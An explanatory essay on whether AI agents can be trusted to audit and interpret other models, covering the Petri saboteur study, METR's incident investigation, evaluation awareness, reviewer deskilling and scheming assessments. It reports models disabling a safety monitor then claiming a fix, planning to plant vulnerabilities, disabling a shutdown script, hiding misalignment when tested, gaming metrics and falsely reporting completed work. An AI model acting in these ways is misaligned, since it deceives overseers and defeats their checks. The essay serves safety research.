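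Petri, Anthropic's later tool, reduces how much people have to read. According to Anthropic, researchers write the starting instructions, and a judge model scores each resulting conversation on several aspects of safety. People then review the transcripts that look most concerning. How well this works depends on whether the important transcripts get high scores.

### One auditor and five models

Treutlein and colleagues tested that in January 2026 with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign, and three were saboteurs that had learned to do things like delete data or break code when working on Anthropic's projects. To make the saboteurs' training examples, the researchers told a model to sabotage its tasks, then removed those instructions and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning that nobody had trained them to hide their behaviour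 from an audit.

Petri ran on all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The auditor was Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the study and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. He had two hours, or less than four seconds per transcript, so he could read only a small selection. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97% for the saboteurs and less than 50% for the benign models.

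The evidence was plain once someone read the right transcript. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor searched for, which left the monitor unable to detect anything, and reported that the service was fixed.

Without Bowman, the agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always picked up the sabotage, but for the other two models this information didn't reach the overall report. Their average scores were also no worse than those of the benign models. Averages can hide rare events. If 1% of a model's transcripts scored 10 and the rest scored 3, for example, the average would be 3.07. The sabotage was also harder to spot because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved erratically more often than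 Anthropic's released models do. Bowman overcame these problems by reviewing the highest-scoring transcripts himself, and the scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful.

This is a real case of the second failure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because most of the individual results were right but the summary was wrong. It also suggests that reviewers with limited time should read the top-ranked transcripts, since two hours with them were more useful than the agent's report. But the experiment itself caused some of the noise. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

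Quieter sabotage would be harder to find this way. As with sandbagging, each transcript might look innocent on its own, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their agents do that effectively. A model that recognised the audit might behave well until it was over. Bowman also had the advantage of knowing that he was sorting saboteurs from benign models, whereas a real auditor would have no such list of possibilities. Even so, he missed some evidence, such as the plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's code that one saboteur wrote when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed".

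### More transcripts than people could read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much larger case, an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each had one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

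The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. They ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. In each sweep, the model went through the transcripts in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read many of the agents' messages, but they read only selected passages of the transcripts, and an analysis agent had picked most of those.

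The analysis was itself hard to review. It came to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis. Spot checks were slow too, because a single message or line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. The researchers often had to accept the agents' accounts of what had happened without checking them.

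METR lists three kinds of error that the team couldn't exclude:

- **Uncaught mistakes.** One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team expects that there were other errors it never found.
- **Slanted selection and summaries.** GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of one malicious code change, which carried a harmless-looking description, didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. When a second agent reviewed the episode, it suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning.
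- **Deliberate deception.** GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

Slant is particularly hard to catch with spot checks, because each passage the agent selected may be real and accurately summarized while the selection as a whole is misleading. One way to check for it is to read passages the agent didn't choose, and METR's team did read some random ones.

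Random sampling also gave the researchers their best check on the data. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts and didn't know how much of the relevant activity these covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent could trace only three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. On either count, most of the activity was missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. When the researchers repeated the test with the new set, an agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and found the likely source of six more. One miss in 100 gives 95% confidence that less than about 5% of messages came from agents outside the set.

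The tracing agent missed half of what OpenAI's search found, but its mistakes were fairly safe because they made the data look less complete than it was. Mistakes that made the data look more complete, such as matching a message to the wrong transcript, would have been more dangerous.

METR thinks a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. However, a purely human investigation would have been impossible in the time available, so the alternative to a partly verified account was hardly any account at all.

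Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of its own records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. An agent-led search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff discovered only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. People could not have done that review, because at one minute per transcript it would have taken more than 150,000 hours.

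The second search found all four known incidents again, and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents shows that a search this large can detect such cases, but it is weaker evidence that the search would detect incidents unlike those four. The first scan also filtered out about 98% of the transcripts, so Claude didn't see them.

### How audits divide the work

By late 2026, Anthropic had also given agents more of the reading in its routine audits. Its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers how often the model treats a situation as a test and acts on that belief. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's belief to a particular choice it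 made. The card reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5.

People do more of the work before and after this stage. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, describes one audit of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. One model conducted the sessions and another scored them on about 30 aspects of behaviour. People also have to decide what the scores mean for the model's safety, although agents have begun to help with this. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

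Readers of a system card therefore see a percentage that summarises thousands of judgments by a model. cheema complains that the Mythos card doesn't make clear how common test awareness was across the audit, and gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed Mythos's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's other results.

People can check the 43% figure by sampling, because it is a rate and doesn't depend on any single transcript. If they read 100 random transcripts and made the same judgment, they could estimate the true share to within about 10 percentage points. They would need to see the internal evidence as well as the conversation, and be able to interpret it. Reading transcripts can't establish whether awareness makes the model behave better, which requires an experiment that changes the awareness and compares the results.

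### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Sampling and ranking both assume that a person who looks at an error can recognise it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually weakens this ability. People who delegate a task get less practice at looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting their first impression, so they get worse at all three. Meanwhile the agents improve, and the errors that remain are the rare ones that take the most skill to spot. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Newcomers may be worse off than experts, because they may never acquire the skill.

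This could plausibly happen in interpretability. In the example about Anna, Tom and the keys, a reviewer has to notice that the recipient was always the last person named. A reviewer who has designed many patching experiments and been misled by a similar pattern is likely to check for this, but one who has only read agents' reports may not think to.

Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence from other kinds of work. Studies of automation have found that people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong, and are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents tend to trust that the agent will follow its plan, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other research reports that people lose skill and vigilance with sustained use of AI. In one early study, people who wrote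 essays with a language model had less connectivity between regions of the brain.

The findings on wrong suggestions and coding plans show that people review badly, but that could be true from their first day, without any loss of skill. Lower brain connectivity while a tool does part of the writing isn't a direct measure of lost skill either. A better test would measure how well the same people catch errors without assistance, before and after months of work with agents. Mitchell and colleagues ran no such test for their position paper, and none of the work they describe concerns interpretability. It is reasonable to expect some loss of skill, but nobody knows how large it would be or how quickly it would happen.

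One objection they answer is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for approval of its actions in the middle of a long plan, which is much more demanding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is weaker for interpretability, because a finished finding with its code and results is much like a returned document, and the reviewer can take their time and rerun the experiment. It applies better to a person who supervises an agent live. But a researcher who stops designing experiments could lose the skill, whether they review finished findings or supervise live.

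Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and more detailed logs necessary but not sufficient, because explanations can be wrong, can bias the reader towards the agent's view, and take attention to read. METR's investigation supports this view. Its team had transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and the main difficulty was that there was far too much to read.

Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary. If developers treat a tired reviewer's approval as a sign of good work, training will favour reports that are easy to approve. An interpretability agent trained this way could learn to write confident summaries and leave out awkward results. Reviewers would then scrutinise the summaries even less, and the next round of training would reinforce the agent's habit. This is a prediction, and Mitchell and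 colleagues don't show that it has happened.

Several of their proposed remedies would suit interpretability. Reviewers could look at the data on an attention head and write down their own hypothesis before they read the agent's. They could also regularly do a whole investigation without AI. Teams could rotate reviewers and watch for people who approve findings as often as before but spend less and less time on each. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may begin to work towards whatever it measures.

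Planting known errors among the findings would do the most to make the sampling figures trustworthy, because it measures the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would then limit the error rate to about 1.2%, compared with 1% for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 12, they need a break or more training, and findings they have already approved may need another look. The planted errors have to resemble the ones agents really make, or a good result means little. At ten minutes each, the 20 extra checks would add just over three hours to the 50 that the sample already takes, plus the time to invent convincing mistakes.

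## Whether interpretability can rest on agents that themselves need to be understood

Sampling and planted errors help people decide how far to rely on a set of findings. But many people want interpretability because they don't know whether to trust capable models, and an interpretability agent is itself a capable model. The worry is that the argument for using agents goes in a circle:

1. People can't tell from a capable model's behaviour alone whether to trust it, so they need to understand its internals.
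2. A large model has too many parts for people to study, so capable agents have to do most of the work.
3. People can't rely on an agent's findings unless they trust the agent.
4. The agent is a capable model, so trusting it requires understanding its internals, and that takes more agents.

If every step holds, agents' findings can never justify trust that people didn't already have, even if the findings are true. The last step only applies the others to the agent itself. Avoiding the circularity requires showing that behaviour is enough to justify trust, that people can do the interpretability work themselves, or that a finding can be reliable even if the agent that reported it isn't.

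### When behaviour is enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved some way towards the view that studying a model's behaviour can be enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems with measurable results. They no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

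In one of their cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a set of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers were able to explain this without examining the model's internals. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

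Another of their cases supports the opposite conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to test awareness from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. However, they found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so they didn't need a full account of the model or a large number of agents. The main doubt is whether the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely but say that researchers have to check for it.

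Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful if models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this possibility as one reason Anthropic's team now focuses more on present-day safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants better white-box monitors, which inspect a model's activations directly.

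This trend would make both the agents and the target models harder to check. A reviewer could still read an agent's code and results, but might not be able to tell why it chose one test over another or whether it noticed a problem and left it out of its report.

### Whether people could do the work

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons, is much more hopeful than Google DeepMind's team about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, he argues that researchers can study most neurons directly instead of first splitting their activity into features with an SAE. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand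 the remaining 2–4%. OpenAI's 2023 project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

If Cammarata is right, findings should be easier to check, because a reviewer can look at the network itself instead of an SAE's imperfect copy of its activity. He also describes how a tool can make a neuron look more confusing than it is. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. The tool had used only earlier text, and in many of the puzzling cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

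Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one job. Others are more sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

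Neurons that are easy to read would make agents easier to supervise, but people would still need the agents because there are too many neurons for them to check one by one. Cammarata himself wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations, and Goodfire expects agents to play a major role in making interpretability improve predictably with computing power.

### Trusting a finding without trusting its author

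The easiest step to reject in this argument is the one from distrusting an agent to distrusting its findings. Mathematicians can accept a proof they have checked without knowing anything about its author, and some interpretability claims are almost as easy to check. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about MechEvalAgent, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many of the findings can be tested causally. Someone who doubts that a component matters can ablate it in an exact copy of the model.

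Nanda and colleagues recommend turning an explanation into a prediction about the model's behaviour. For example, researchers have claimed that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Anyone with a copy of the model can test this, and the result doesn't depend on whether the claim's author was careful or honest.

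How much a test can establish depends on the claim. A single experiment can confirm that a specific change has a specific effect on the inputs tested. No number of successful experiments can prove that a component always does something, though one counterexample can refute it. A claim that nothing in a model does something, such as track whether the model is being tested, is even harder to confirm, because the search may have missed the right component or input. Many of the claims that matter most for safety are of this kind.

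Tests can also make a correct claim appear to fail, because other parts of the network may compensate when researchers remove a component. Someone has to judge whether that has happened. If agents choose the tests and interpret the results, people are again relying on the agents' judgement.

#### Using weaker or different models

Another option is to give the work to a less worrying model, such as one too weak to plan a deception or one trained separately from the target. In a November 2026 forum post, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt claims that weaker models can interpret larger ones. tsogt bases this on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If that is true, a small model may already have most of the concepts that a large one uses.

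But the small model would be least useful for concepts that only the large one has. The models' similarity could also give them the same blind spots, as the correlated errors of leading models from different companies suggest.

Weaker models are also worse at the job. Qwen3-Coder, for example, scored low in the HyVE tests. Training can't easily fix this, because training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision is an open research problem, according to Wen and colleagues. For now, weaker models seem better suited to narrow checks, such as rerunning another agent's code and comparing the numbers, than to replacing the stronger agent.

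#### Extending trust from checked cases

People rely on many things without understanding how they work inside. A laboratory can trust an instrument that has given the right readings on known samples, and a patient can trust a surgeon with a good record. Agents can build up a similar record on planted behaviours, circuits with known answers and random samples of their real findings, without anyone needing to understand the agents' internals.

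An agent's good record is only evidence about similar cases, though, and people may not be able to tell whether a new case is similar. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a better one. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad test. People who could reliably recognise a good honesty test would notice, but they wouldn't need to rely on the agent's record.

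The checks behind the record can be wrong too. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a fairly successful run in which an agent spent some of its time gaming the metric. The researcher in charge knew the task well but missed this, and the team discovered it only when they analysed the logs.

### Error, bias and deception

How well these replies work depends on what has gone wrong. An agent may make an honest error, such as mistaking a bug for a result. It may share a bias with its reviewers, so they all find the same wrong answer convincing. Or it may know the right answer and hide it.

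| | Honest error | Shared bias | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the claim directly | Works if the claim is testable | Works only if someone thinks of a test that could expose the bias | Works if a sceptic chooses and runs the test, but misses omissions |
| Use a weaker or different model | Helps, but a weaker model makes more errors of its own | Helps only where the models' errors differ | Helps if the model has no reason to join in and is able to notice |
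| Extend trust from checked cases | Works if new cases resemble the checked ones | Fails if the people checking have the same bias | Fails if the agent can tell which cases people will check |

Deception is a reasonable concern because models sometimes give explanations that don't reflect what produced their answers (Barez, 2026, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*). Direct tests hold up best against deception, since a dishonest agent can't change the result of an experiment that someone else runs on a separate copy of the model. But the agent can still decide what to report, so someone could confirm every claim in its report without learning that it had left out an important feature. This is one reason METR's team couldn't rule out deception by the agent that analysed its transcripts.

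An agent that recognises a planted behaviour as a test can work carefully on it and mislead people elsewhere. It can't tell in advance which findings will be checked if reviewers draw a random sample after it has submitted them all. Because every finding has the same chance of selection, the sample gives a fair estimate of how often the agent misleads people in ways they can recognise, though it will probably miss a single important lie.

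Shared bias is harder to deal with because nobody is trying to hide anything. Suppose researchers and agents all assume that an SAE captures every concept a model uses. The agents will search the SAE's features for deception, and reviewers will confirm that they searched properly, but nobody will look for concepts the SAE missed. Even if all their tests are sound, they won't test the assumption itself unless someone doubts it.

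### Where flawed judgement lets errors pass

Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments could be misleading even without sabotage. They start by distinguishing "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because people will approve the errors.

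Human science has the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. But if a developer concludes that a dangerous model is safe and releases it, the harm may come before the correction. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can measure progress in AI capabilities by results such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

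Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human errors, partly because developers train models on human approval. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of those. The reports contain fewer errors, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 71%.

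Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming, the pursuit of a hidden objective, in a file called `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test sees the name, it may infer the test's purpose. A reviewer could approve every line of the code without considering the file's name.

Today's models also make plenty of less subtle errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but the researchers expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

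#### Ten results that depend on one assumption

Combining findings is itself a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues give the hypothetical example of ten papers that all suggest a model isn't scheming but assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and agents run ten studies of its features. Each study will always look reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is. If the studies are independent and all ten look reassuring, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

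Now suppose all ten studies use the same SAE, and there is a 10% chance that it misses the features involved in scheming. In that case, every study will look reassuring whatever the truth is. The chance of ten reassuring results from a scheming model is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is scheming falls only to about 2.5%, roughly 100 times the first estimate. More studies with the same SAE would barely lower it further. A study that didn't use the SAE would be worth more than another hundred that did.

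#### From easy claims to hard ones

Bowkis and colleagues count evidence from a model's internals among the *proxies* for alignment, meaning things researchers can measure in place of what they really want to know. Interpretability therefore doesn't avoid the problem of judgement, but some of its claims depend on judgement much more than others:

| An agent's claim | How to test it | What people still have to judge |
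|---|---|---|
| Ablating this head cut correct answers from 48 to 12 | Rerun the code | Very little |
| This head copies the recipient's name | Try sentences where other explanations predict something else | Which other explanations to consider |
| This circuit produces the behaviour | Replace the signals from everything outside the circuit | Which inputs to use and how much error to accept |
| This feature represents deception | Steer with it and try new texts | What counts as deception |
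| This model has no hidden goal | Search in many different ways | Whether the search was thorough enough |

The claims near the top are the safest to leave to agents, because an outsider can easily expose a mistake. A developer would most like to make the claims near the bottom before releasing a model, and these usually depend on many claims higher up.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more of these judgements. At first, people set the goals and decide what the results mean. Later, agents might propose new metrics and concepts and write the safety assessment. A flaw in an agent's metric would then affect every later study that relied on it. This needn't always go badly. In another of the runs at Arcadia Impact, the agents immediately reached the maximum score on their assigned metric, spent the rest of their time designing new metrics, and eventually produced a correct and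 useful result, though people had to recognise that it was correct.

### Choosing problems that can be scored

One response is to give agents only work that doesn't depend on this kind of judgement. Anthropic cites Bowkis and colleagues in explaining why its automated alignment researchers worked on failures that already had public benchmarks, where an objective score shows whether a method works. The study's paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

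Google DeepMind's team recommends something similar for interpretability, whether people or agents do the work. Each project should have a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks a larger goal. An auditing game, for example, could be the proxy task for finding hidden aims in future models. The team came to this view partly through its work on SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE rebuilt a model's activity, and later decided that these scores were little evidence of whether SAEs were useful.

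Nanda and colleagues warn that proxy tasks can fail too. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss any lie the model had planned more carefully. They also point out a weakness in the auditing game that Marks and colleagues played with human teams. The auditors had the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so some of the winning methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. Those methods might not work on a model with a hidden goal if its training data contained no such documents.

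### Helping people to judge

Other proposals try to improve human judgement rather than do without it. Barez's research agenda would let experts in a field question a model about its answers without having to know how AI works. An interpretability agent would turn the expert's question into a hypothesis about the model's internals, choose the tools to test it, and explain the result in the expert's terms. If the expert found a mistake, the agent would edit the model and check for side effects.

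In Barez's main example, a medical model links a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, and the agent explains that the model relied on how common the deficiency is in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which this assumption doesn't hold, so she rejects the diagnosis. Barez would judge explanations by how often they help experts catch errors like this, rather than by whether experts find them satisfying. An explanation that makes a doctor trust a wrong answer would count as a failure.

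This check doesn't require people to trust the agent's medical knowledge. But the doctor can judge only whether the reason is a good one, not whether the model used it. If the model relied on something else, such as the clinic's name, a false explanation about age groups would lead the doctor to correct an error the model never made. Because the agent's edits would be permanent, this mistake could also affect later patients. The explanation therefore still needs a causal test, such as changing the patient's age group and the clinic's name separately to see which one changes the diagnosis.

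Bowkis and colleagues discuss ways to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until a person can decide it by settling a single point. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions of these methods are enough. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Someone also has to combine the answers, and if the answers share an assumption, this is no easier than combining papers that share one.

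One of their suggestions is to have agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. To score the condensed version, another agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from it. This would reduce the reading, but a condensed version that repeated the original's mistakes could still get a perfect score.

They also propose testing directly whether people can catch errors with agents' help. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would use other agents to look for them. The researchers could then record which kinds of error were missed and which review methods caught the most. For interpretability, the hidden errors could range from a wrong number in a table to a false assumption that all the papers share.
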